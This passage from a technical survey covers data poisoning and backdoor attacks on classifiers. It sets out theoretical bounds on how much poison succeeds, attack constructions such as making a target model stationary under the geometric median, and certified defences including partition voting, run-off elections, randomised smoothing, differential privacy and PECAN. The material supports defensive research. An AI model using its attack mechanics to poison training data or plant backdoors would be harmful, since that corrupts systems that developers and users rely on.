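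Manoj and Blum proved that, for the triggers available to the attacker, a memorisation capacity of at least 1 is both necessary and sufficient for a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack is of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the attack's permitted failure rate on triggered inputs and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The amount of clean data does not appear in this formula. With enough clean data, the poison rate can be as close to zero as one likes and the attack still works.

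The formula includes the VC dimension, d. For a failure rate of 1%, it gives about 1,000 poisoned examples when d is 10 and about 10,000 when d is 100, ignoring constants. That many examples are enough for an attack, but far fewer can also be enough, so the formula doesn't show that attackers need more poison against more complex models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives constructions that use just one poisoned example.

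The theorem assumes that some model fits the clean data perfectly and that the learner accepts any model with no errors on the combined training set. It doesn't cover an attacker willing to sacrifice a little clean accuracy, or a more careful learner. Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger is no larger than the gap between the two classes, and the learner limits the size of the model's weights, then no permitted model can fit both the clean and poisoned data with the required margin. Training then fails to reach zero loss, which warns the developer that something is wrong. In this one setting, the result gives some mathematical support to the conjecture by Barreno and colleagues that a penalty on complexity removes what an attacker would exploit.

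The two researchers also tried a related method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained models to withstand small worst-case changes to each image and found that the training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples. Low training loss was associated with resistance to the backdoor.

### The poison of dimensionality

A larger model can also weaken a defence that limits the influence of each training example. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) studied linear regression, which predicts a number, and logistic regression, which predicts a probability. Without a defence, a single unrestricted poisoned example can make any model the attacker chooses the best fit to the data in both cases, whatever the number of parameters. Model size can matter once the developer replaces the average gradient with an alternative that is less sensitive to extreme values.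 Hoang considered the geometric median and the clipped mean, which shortens every gradient longer than some limit before averaging.

Let H be the number of honest examples, P the number of poisoned ones and D the number of parameters. Hoang proved that if

D ≥ 169 H²/P²

then, for any target model, an attacker can almost always choose the P examples so that the target becomes a stationary point, meaning that training stops if it gets there. The theorem does not show that training will get there from every starting point. It assumes that the honest inputs are random with no preferred direction, and that the attacker controls the inputs as well as their labels.

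This happens because two random directions in a space of D dimensions are almost perpendicular when D is large. On average, a step along one moves only about 1/√D as far along the other, or a hundredth as far with 10,000 parameters. Each honest example therefore pulls the model mostly in an irrelevant direction and only slightly towards the right answer, but the attacker can make all the poisoned examples pull in the same chosen direction. Poison begins to dominate when P exceeds about H/√D, or equivalently when D exceeds about H²/P².

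Against the geometric median the attack is simple:

1. The attacker picks a target model.
2. The attacker generates P random inputs and labels each with the target's own answer.
3. At the target, the poisoned examples fit perfectly, so their gradients are all zero and favour staying put.
4. The honest gradients still pull away from the target, but in so many directions that they largely cancel. If they add up to a length of no more than P, after each has been scaled to length 1, the geometric median is zero and the model does not move.

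In linear regression, the poisoned inputs can come from the same distribution as the clean ones, so checking the inputs alone would not reveal them.

For a million honest examples and 10,000 poisoned ones, the formula gives a threshold of 1.69 million parameters. But the theorem has another condition, that H be at least 6,272 × D × ln D. At 1.69 million parameters this comes to about 150 billion honest examples, so the theorem does not cover the case of a million. A rougher calculation suggests that the attack on the geometric median works there anyway. The honest gradients, scaled to length 1, typically add up to a length of at most

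√(H + H²/D)

which here is about 1,260, well below the 10,000 poisoned examples. By the same estimate, slightly more than 10,000 parameters would be enough. The factor of 169 and the huge number of honest examples seem to come from the method of proof.

Hoang leaves open whether every defence fails in this way or only these two. The filtering methods of Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest the second, at least for linear regression. Given well-behaved inputs and enough data, their error bound does not grow with the number of parameters. With 1.69 million parameters and 1% poison, "enough" means about 169 million examples, ignoring constants, and Hoang's theorem assumes almost a thousand times as many. Filtering would therefore keep a guarantee in a setting where the geometric median has none. The practical lesson is narrower than the title of Hoang's paper suggests, although few developers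 have that much data.

Hoang also tested the effect of reducing the number of dimensions, using artificial data in which each feature mattered less than the one before. Hoang trained models on 5,000 honest examples plus some poisoned ones, using only the first d features, for various values of d. The defences were the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values in each coordinate before averaging. As d grew, the error first fell, because the model had more information, and then rose, because the attacker had more directions to exploit. Eventually the trained model did worse than one that had learned nothing. The best value of d fell as the number of poisoned examples rose. For linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned examples among 5,002 did serious harm.

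The same U-shaped curve appeared on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with at most 1% poison. This is one of the cleaner tests of model size. The models passed each image through a fixed set of random features and trained only a linear classifier on top, so Hoang could change the number of parameters while keeping everything else the same.

The test still favors the attacker, who supplied gradients directly. In linear and logistic regression, an unrestricted input can produce any gradient. But real images have pixel values within a fixed range, so an attacker who could submit only images might do less damage. The logistic models also overfitted the artificial data without poison, which accounts for some of the harm from extra features.

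For neural networks, Hoang offers only an informal argument. In a task with C classes, each example can pull the network in one of C directions, so the threshold might be on the order of C × H²/P². Hoang expects the true threshold to be higher, because a real network's gradients are far from random in direction and because an attacker may not be able to find an input that produces the gradient they want.

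### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, start from the clean data that a task requires and leave the number of parameters aside. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input correctly. They conjecture that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

N/n

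poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. If 500 clean examples are enough and the training set has 50,000, the limit is of the order of 100. The intuition is that a random sample of 500 from a set with 100 poisoned examples will contain one of them on average. The attacker in this model knows how the clean data are distributed and can both insert and remove examples.

Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions, provably tolerates about N/n poisoned examples if each part is large enough for most of the models to be right. It is only conjectured that no defence can do much better.

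Wang and colleagues studied three idealised tasks. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find out which of k labels goes with which group. It needs on the order of k clean examples, and an attacker can defeat any learner by poisoning about 1/k of the data. In the hardest, the labels of m inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise each one. It needs about m examples, and an attacker can defeat any learner by poisoning about 1/m of the data. The third task has k classes, each spread around a centre in a bell curve. They proved that a learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples for this task and that an attacker can succeed by poisoning about Δ/k of the data, where Δ measures how easily the two nearest classes can be told apart.

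The third result matches the conjecture only if k/Δ examples are also enough to learn the task, and they may not be for classes that overlap heavily. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the learner has to say which side is more likely. The learner needs roughly 10,000 clean tosses to be about 98% sure. Given a million tosses, the conjecture would put the limit on the order of 100 poisoned tosses. But a learner who counts all million will see about 510,000 heads and 490,000 tails, so an attacker would have to flip about 10,000 tosses to produce a tie. The gap between these two limits widens as the bias shrinks, so no constant factor can close it.

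The conjecture therefore looks wrong for tasks with very noisy labels, where pooling all the data works better than voting among small groups. It remains plausible where most labels are reliable, as in the first two idealised tasks.

### Capacity and data efficiency

For tasks of that kind, the conjecture agrees with the VC-dimension result. In the worst case, learning to an error of ε takes about d/ε clean examples. Substituting this for n gives a tolerable poison rate of ε/d, which is Hanneke and colleagues' ε = ηd rearranged. Higher capacity lowers tolerance here because finding the right model in a more flexible class takes more clean examples.

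On a particular task, though, a model with more capacity does not necessarily need more data. A large model that has already learned useful features may need fewer examples than a small one that has not. If the small model needs 1,000 examples and the large one needs 250, the rule gives the large one four times the tolerance. Wang and colleagues' formula depends on data efficiency, so expressiveness matters only as far as it changes that. Hoang cites them as having proved that the lethal dose falls as models become more expressive. Their idealised tasks fit that reading, because memorising unrelated labels takes more data than naming known groups.

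Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of data efficiency on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images. They kept the network design and the voting defence the same but changed the data augmentation, which randomly alters images during training. They also trained the new versions for longer, with smaller steps and batches, so augmentation was not the only difference.

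| Dataset | Data needed for the same accuracy | Poisoned examples the defence could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About half | About twice as many |
| GTSRB | A quarter to a third | More than three times as many |

Because each model needed less data, the group could divide the training set into more parts and train more voting models without losing accuracy, so an attacker had to corrupt more of them. The certified tolerance rose almost exactly as N/n predicts, which is good evidence that efficient learners make this defence stronger. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, because the experiment did not look for defences that beat the limit.

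Wang and colleagues also examined a case that seemed to contradict their findings. A defence based on nearest neighbours, which labels an image by the most similar training images, had tolerated far more poison than voting when the required accuracy was low. This defence measured similarity with hand-designed image features, and voting became about as resilient when its models were given the same features. The advantage had come from prior knowledge about images, which reduced the need for data.

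Hoang added parameters, while Wang and colleagues improved data efficiency in a network of fixed design. Neither study varied capacity and data efficiency separately in the same experiment. Their results are compatible, since features that carry little information add directions an attacker can use without making learning quicker. Wang and colleagues' guarantee applies to the voting defence, not to a single ordinary training run.

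### Experiments on small classifiers

Researchers began to separate the effects of complexity experimentally before most of these theorems existed. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied attackers who cannot see the model they want to poison and so design the attack on a substitute. They tested a wide range of linear and non-linear classifiers and found that whether the attack carries over depends mainly on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the substitute is. The success of a poisoning attack in an experiment can therefore reflect the attacker's model as well as the victim's, so comparing a small target with a large one may mislead if the substitute suits one of them better.

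*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) proposed a way to measure vulnerability beyond the attack's final success rate. The method introduces the poisoned examples gradually and records how quickly the model's loss on them falls. A faster drop means the model learns the backdoor more easily. The method also records how far the parameters move from their original values as the model learns the backdoor. These measurements are useful because final success rates are often too close to 100% to show which model is easier to poison. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all three classifiers tested, on both datasets, while accuracy on clean data hardly changed. The damage from simple label flipping, by contrast, differed by type of model and by dataset.

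More recent work has returned to regularisation, the penalty on complexity that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analysed kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between inputs and serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. Suppose there are m nearly identical poisoned examples among n training examples, and that they dominate the model's response to the trigger. With a penalty of strength λ, and similarity scaled so that identical inputs score 1, the poison achieves a share of its maximum effect equal to

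m / (m + nλ)

With 50,000 training examples and a penalty of 0.001, nλ is 50, so 50 poisoned examples have half the maximum effect and 450 have 90% of it. If the penalty is ten times as strong, it takes 500 poisoned examples to reach half the maximum effect.

In this simplified model, whether an attacker needs a fixed count or a fixed rate of poisoned examples depends on how the developer adjusts λ as the dataset grows. If λ stays the same, the formula implies that the number needed grows in proportion to the dataset, so the attacker needs a fixed rate. If the developer reduces λ in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, nλ stays constant and a fixed count is enough.

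Granziol then tested a different penalty on a 110-layer neural network, one that discouraged the network from reacting sharply to small changes in the image. Granziol proved that in kernel regression this penalty reduces the model's ability to fit its data. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stronger penalties lowered the attack success rate but always lowered accuracy on clean images too. Data augmentation alone did little against the backdoor, but when it was combined with the penalty, the attacker needed far more poison. Training for 450 passes through the data instead of 90 recovered some of the lost accuracy but also made the backdoor more effective, though Granziol judged the overall trade-off better with the longer training.

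These experiments support the old conjecture that limiting a model's complexity protects it, though with a tradeoff. They also show why a developer may not notice the backdoor without such limits. The network mapped poisoned images to almost the same internal features as genuine images of the target class. Granziol proved that in the kernel model, when the match is close enough, the attack keeps its full effect while the sharp response that one kind of detector relies on shrinks towards zero. In linear models, that response grows with the attack, so the attack can't be hidden this way.

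A network can also become more vulnerable without gaining any parameters. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) compared models whose internal features stay fixed during training with models that learn their features from the data. They analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of data, each following a bell curve. The attacker takes a share π of the examples in one class, adds a trigger of strength α to them and switches their labels.

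With fixed features, the model can respond only to the shift in the average that the poison causes. It tilts its boundary by an amount proportional to πα, and a triggered input then moves a distance α along that tilt, so the effect depends on πα². A neuron that learns its features can come to compute the square of the input's component along the trigger. Both the weight of this feature and its value on triggered inputs then grow with α², and the effect depends on πα⁴. At low poison rates, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate changes as follows, relative to the strength needed at 1%:

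| Poison rate | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3.2 |

The attack's maximum success rate is the same in both cases, but the attack needs a much weaker trigger to reach it when the model has learned features. Accuracy on clean data barely changes in either case. In experiments on artificial data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks on networks that learned their features needed a weaker trigger at every poison rate tested.

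The exact theory assumes that the neuron's feature lines up perfectly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the whole neuron instead, the alignment reached between 60% and 95% of its maximum, so the effect is real but the assumption overstates it. By contrast, a fixed random feature in a high-dimensional space hardly overlaps with the trigger and barely helps the attacker. Adding dimensions therefore does not always make a model easier to poison.

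*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses regularised linear models with about as many features as examples. In these models, the attack success rate rises with the strength of the trigger in training, peaks and then falls. Seddik and Seddik found no such decline, but they used the same trigger strength in training and testing. In practice, an attacker may have to use a weaker trigger on the finished model. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also finds that the attack works best when the trigger lies in a direction where the clean data vary little. Manoj and Blum's unused features are the extreme case, because the clean data do not vary at all in those directions.

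Seddik and Seddik present their theory as consistent with experiments in which a nearly constant number of documents poisoned language models of very different sizes. The theory explains only part of that result. Their formula predicts that poisoning gets harder only slowly as the dataset grows, but it does not predict a constant count. If the attacker keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed while the dataset grows tenfold, the poison rate falls to a tenth, and by the formula the trigger must become about 1.8 times as strong to have the same effect.

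## Guarantees from voting and added noise

A developer can certify a neural network's predictions without analysing the network. One way is to split the training data among many models, so that each example affects only one of them, and have the models vote. Another is to add enough random noise during training that a few examples can hardly change the outcome. Both methods work with networks that the theorems on averages don't cover, but they usually reduce accuracy.

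### Voting among separate models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the voting defence that later inspired the Lethal Dose Conjecture. It has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the total by k and uses the remainder as the number of the part.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
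3. Every model classifies the new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on the example itself. If the developer dealt examples out in order, an attacker who inserted one at the start would shift all the later ones into different parts and change every model. Under the fixed rule, inserting or deleting an example changes only one part and therefore only one model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

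Suppose 60 of 100 models vote "cat", 30 vote "dog" and 10 vote for something else. At worst, one inserted example turns a cat vote into a dog vote, which narrows the gap of 30 by 2. After 14 insertions cat still leads by at least 46 to 44, and a fifteenth can produce a tie at 45. Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed list, so the prediction tolerates 15 insertions if cat comes before dog and 14 if it comes after. The general formula, rounded down, is

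(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The same vote therefore tolerates only seven altered examples. Even a unanimous vote of k models can't tolerate more than k/2 insertions.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network's design or the distribution of the data, but it pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned example can completely control any model trained on it.

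Levine and Feizi tested the defence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions against which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
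| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The best figures are 0.85% of the training set for MNIST and 0.018% for CIFAR-10. With 1,000 parts, there is no figure for CIFAR-10 because the vote is wrong more than half the time.

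### Why small parts reduce accuracy

When a developer splits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 250 parts, each model learns from 200 images, or about 20 per class. Voting corrects some of the resulting errors, because the models make different mistakes, but it can't make up for the missing data. Splitting the data into more parts gives an attacker more votes to overturn, but it also weakens each model and narrows the majorities.

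Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the drawbacks of these defenses on a much larger dataset, a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small training images in 1,000 classes.

| Models | Accuracy | Most insertions any prediction could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 2 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3 |
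| 9 | 23.6% | 4 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 8 |

With three models, the defence lost almost a third of the accuracy and protected against at most one inserted image. Wang and Feizi also made the voting models narrower to save computing time, but this explains little of the loss. A single network as narrow as those in the four-model vote scored 50.7% when trained on all the data. The loss was smaller on the easier task of including the correct label among 100 best guesses, where a single model succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for 16 models.

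Computing time was less of an obstacle. Training all 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single wide one. But the narrow models took longer to classify the 50,000 test images, about two minutes instead of 15 seconds.

A base model that needs less data to learn raises the certificate. If it reaches the same accuracy with half as many examples, the developer can train 200 models instead of 100, and a vote of 60 to 30 becomes 120 to 60. Doubling the gap also doubles the number of insertions the prediction can tolerate, to 29 or 30. Wang and colleagues used better data augmentation to double or triple the certificates in their experiments in this way.

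Levine and Feizi also developed a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. Since the images are trustworthy, the developer can learn visual features from all of them without labels. Each voting model then starts from those features and needs labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, each model had 50 labels, yet the average model was right 75.8% of the time and the vote 89.0%. For at least half the test images, the vote was guaranteed to stay correct with up to 392 flipped labels. On the simpler task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised version was right 95.5% of the time, and every correct prediction was guaranteed to withstand 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. That is close to half, the point at which labels no longer show which class is which.

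The guarantee would fail if an attacker could tamper with the images, because all the voting models share the features learned from them. Likewise, if a developer builds every voting model on one downloaded network, the vote may be accurate, but the guarantee covers only the data added afterwards.

### Stronger certificates from the same data

The certificate for a simple vote assumes that every poisoned example affects a model that was voting for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) replaces this assumption with a more exact count. Its method, Finite Aggregation, splits the data into k × d small pieces and gives each piece to d of k × d models. As in a simple vote, each model learns from 1/k of the data and each example reaches 1/k of the models.

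The gain comes from knowing how the models in each group vote. An attacker can narrow the gap between the winner and the runner-up by 2 by switching a model's vote from the winner to the runner-up, and by 1 by switching a vote from a third label to the runner-up. A model that already votes for the runner-up can't be used to narrow the gap. If an example reaches four models, and two vote for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for a third label, that example can narrow the gap by at most 5, whereas the simple method would allow for 8. The certificate then adds up the effects of the most damaging groups the attacker could choose.

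*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses votes that a simple majority vote wastes. After a first round, every model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher. Suppose 40 of 100 models vote for cat, 30 vote for dog, and the other 30 are spread over other labels with at most five votes each. A simple vote tolerates four or five insertions. If 20 of those other 30 models prefer cat to dog, the run-off ends 60 to 40, and the prediction tolerates nine or ten.

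An attacker could also interfere with the first round, by keeping cat out of the run-off or by getting a third label into it. The certificate has to cover every possible attack, so it is set by the one that needs the fewest changes to the training data. In this example, both first-round attacks need more changes than winning the run-off for dog.

To improve the method further, an anonymous reviewer suggested that Rezaei and colleagues train several models on each part from different random starting points and average their scores before the part casts its vote. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, showing the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified against the stated number of insertions or deletions. The other methods all train 32 times as many models as the simple vote.

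| Method | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Averaged models with run-off | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

At 20 changes, the last method certifies more than twice as many images as the others. But none of these methods can certify images against much more than 25 changes, since an attacker who controls more than half of the votes can choose the winner. Wang and colleagues found that a simple vote with 250 parts certified 13.6% of images against 50 changes, though its accuracy on clean data was only 55.8%.

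The run-off requires no extra training. For CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training the models for a simple vote with a run-off took about three hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation, which used 16 times as many models. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy on clean data because it also counts the votes of models that perform poorly on the given input.

Later work has extended voting to other data and made the certificates more exact. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to graphs, where examples are linked and so can't be divided up one by one. The method assigns each link to a part using the features of the two items it joins, so an attacker who changes one link or label affects only one part. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026)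 addresses the difference between the true number of label changes a prediction can withstand and a safe lower bound on that number.

### Adding noise to the training data

Randomised smoothing began as a defence against evasion attacks on finished models. The defender runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. To defend against poisoning, the defender instead makes many noisy copies of the training data, trains a model on each and takes the most common answer. If an answer stays the same under large random changes to the data, a much smaller deliberate change can't overturn it.

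For noise that follows a bell curve, the guarantee is precise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the share of models that give the leading answer. If an attacker moves the data by a total distance r, the share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The leading answer keeps its majority as long as

r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

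If 84% of the models agree, the permitted distance is about σ. The distance doubles at 97.7% agreement and triples at 99.9%. The developer can also increase it by adding more noise, but the models then learn less from the data.

Noise can also be applied to labels. Levine and Feizi describe an earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues that is equivalent to training many models, each on labels flipped at random with a fixed probability, and taking their most common answer. Rosenfeld's group used only linear classifiers, so they could calculate the result without training thousands of models. Predictions for at least half the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 175 flipped labels, compared with 392 for voting among models trained on separate parts of the data.

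Smoothing the images themselves gives much weaker certificates, because the limit applies to the total change across the whole training set. Levine and Feizi cite a version by Weber and colleagues that was tested on 13,007 handwritten digits. Its largest reported certificate was equivalent to a change of two pixels across the entire dataset.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, tried to reduce the damage that noise does to accuracy. They study clean-label attacks that make small, calculated changes to images. The defence adds noise to every training image, which swamps the attacker's changes. A diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, then restores a natural-looking image for training.

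Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 models to obtain certificates for CIFAR-10. Each model took 15 seconds to train, so the total was 1.7 days on one processor. Accuracy on clean data ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot. The attacker's budget is again a total over all the images, so a budget of 1 lets the attacker alter one image by a distance of 1, or 100 images by 0.01 each.

The defence did far better against actual attacks than its certificates guaranteed. Without the defence, one attack on a model fine-tuned from an existing network succeeded every time. With the lowest level of noise, it succeeded 4% of the time, and accuracy on clean data fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Against models trained from scratch, the attacks succeeded 2% to 16% of the time. Even a single training run on denoised data worked in practice, but it can't give a certificate, because certificates depend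 on agreement among many models.

These experiments are good evidence that the defense works against the seven attacks tested, but the proof covers only small changes to existing images, not false labels or new examples. The proof also assumes that the diffusion model hasn't been poisoned, so the developer has to trust the data used to train that model too.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. Someone who sees the trained model should barely be able to tell whether it learned from any particular record. The same property limits poisoning, because an example that barely changes the model can't do much harm.

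A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ by one example, and any set B of possible outcomes,

P(M(X) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ B) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. If models trained on clean data misclassify a certain input 10% of the time, ten poisoned examples can raise that to at most 27%, and 16 to just under 50%. With 17, the bound passes 50% and no longer guarantees that the right answer is the most common one. The bound grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, so protection that is strong against one example can be useless against 20.

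The usual way to train a network like this is DP-SGD. At each training step, it picks a random batch of examples, clips their gradients as in the clipped mean that Hoang studied, and adds random noise to the total. Clipping limits each example's influence, and the noise hides most of what remains. Longer training weakens the guarantee, because each example gets more chances to influence the model.

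A single pair of ε and δ describes this protection only roughly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole curve, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. It also treats each combination of added and removed examples separately. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave stronger certificates for DP-SGD than an earlier method by Liu and colleagues. The earlier analysis had not allowed for several poisoned examples moving the gradient further than one can, so Saxena and colleagues also compared their results with a corrected version.

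Even with this improvement, the developer has to train many models to estimate how often each answer occurs. The noise that provides the guarantee can also reduce accuracy.

### Backdoors

The voting certificate applies to the input as given, including any trigger. It guarantees that poisoning hasn't changed the vote on that input, so it protects the user only if models trained on clean data would have classified the input correctly. Wang and Feizi explicitly assume that the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data.

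They also tested voting on ImageNet against backdoor attacks that far exceeded what the certificates cover. The attacker placed a black square in the centre of some training images and changed their labels to the target class. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Single model | Vote of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
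| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

No certificate for 16 models can cover more than eight insertions, yet the vote almost stopped an attack that used 3,843 images and a one-pixel trigger, which is hard to learn. Splitting the data leaves each part with about the same poison rate but only a sixteenth of the poisoned images. Wang and Feizi conclude that the attack needs a certain number of poisoned images to succeed, even if the rate stays the same. The results fit that conclusion, but the 16 models were also narrower and much less accurate than the single model, and may have missed the one-pixel trigger for that reason. With the larger trigger, voting no longer helps once there is enough poison.

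The assumption about triggers can fail. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, attacked a malware detector by poisoning 0.1% of its 600,000 training examples and altering up to three features of each malicious program as a trigger. Simple voting classified 24.9% of the malware with triggers as harmless and certified that wrong label, compared with 2.0% of the malware without triggers.

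PECAN adds a check for triggers to the vote. For each voting model, existing verification software tries to prove that no trigger up to a certain size could change the model's answer. If the proof fails, the certificate treats that model as one the attacker may control. The number of insertions or deletions that the prediction can tolerate, rounded down, is

(proven votes for the winner − proven votes for the runner-up − unproven votes − t) / 2

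In the earlier vote of 60 to 30, suppose the software can't prove ten of the winner's votes and five of the runner-up's. The tolerance then falls from 15 to (50 − 25 − 15) / 2 = 5, or from 14 to 4 if the runner-up wins ties.

With 3,000 models, PECAN reduced the attack success rate on the malware from 66.4% to 1.2%, but it gave no certified answer for 77.4% of the files. About 5% of the certified answers were wrong. Without the certificates, a vote of the same models gave an answer for every file and was wrong on 25.5% of them. PECAN could therefore be one part of a malware scanner, but something else would have to classify most of the files.

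PECAN was less useful for more complex networks because the verification software fails more often on deep networks, so Zhang and colleagues used simple fully connected ones. They estimated that a more powerful verifier would take 42 minutes to certify one small photograph for 100 networks of a standard modern design. Complex networks are therefore harder to prove safe, but this doesn't show that they are easier to poison.

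Saxena and colleagues replaced the verification software with random noise on the input, which works for any network. Imagine picking one of N voting models at random. If an attacker has inserted R examples, the chance of picking an affected model is at most R/N. Let b be the most that a permitted trigger can change the probability of any answer once the input is noisy. Poisoning and trigger together can then change that probability by at most

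R/N + (1 − R/N) × b

Suppose that, on clean data, a randomly chosen model labels the noisy input cat 60% of the time and dog 30% of the time. The attacker can lower cat and raise dog by up to this total each, so cat stays ahead as long as the total is below 15 percentage points. Without a trigger, b is 0 and a vote of 100 models tolerates 14 insertions, as before. If b is 5%, the vote tolerates ten, because ten insertions give a total of 14.5 points and 11 give 15.5. The full method uses the whole privacy curve and can sometimes certify more.

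For bell-curve noise, a b of 5% allows a trigger only about an eighth as large as the noise's standard deviation. A visible patch is usually much larger, and enough noise to hide it would also hide the image's contents. Saxena and colleagues combined this input noise with DP-SGD and, separately, with voting, and certified both combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their method handles a wider range of training procedures than earlier certificates for backdoors, but the images in both datasets are small, and the triggers must be small too.

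### Single predictions and limited budgets

A developer usually has only data that may already be poisoned. The certificates still work, because turning poisoned data back into clean data takes the same number of changes as poisoning it did. If the attacker stayed within the certified limit, the models trained on the poisoned data give the same answer as models trained on the clean data would. Zhang and colleagues proved this for PECAN.

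The certificate covers only one prediction at a time, however. A test set can show what share of predictions is likely to be certified but not, in advance, which ones. An attacker can still plant a backdoor that works on inputs whose predictions aren't certified. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, a simple vote leaves about 80% of the test images without a certified correct answer at 20 changes.

For the model as a whole, however, the published figures are slightly too pessimistic, because they assume the attacker can choose a new set of changes to the training data, up to the full limit, for each test image. An attacker might be able to change either of two correct predictions but not both, in which case neither would be certified even though one would always remain correct. Wang and colleagues calculated the difference only for a single insertion or deletion, because larger numbers of changes take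 too long to compute. For CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, a simple vote certified 67.9% of the test images individually, while at least 68.8% of the test set would be correct after any one change.

These experiments also used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model makes a long series of word choices, each depending on the ones before it. To guarantee a whole answer in the same way, a developer would need a certificate for every choice.

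The budget is the more serious limit, because the developer rarely knows how much data an attacker controls. If each voting model needs n examples, a dataset of N examples can train N/n models, which tolerate at most N/(2n) insertions, a poison rate of 1/(2n) regardless of the dataset's size. For models that need 1,000 examples, the maximum is 0.05%. To withstand a contractor who supplies one example in fifty, each model would have to learn its task from 25 examples or fewer. When MNIST was split into 3,000 parts, each model learned from only 20 images, and even then half of the test images were certified against no more than 509 insertions, less than 1% of the training set.

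## Guarantees from bounding the training run

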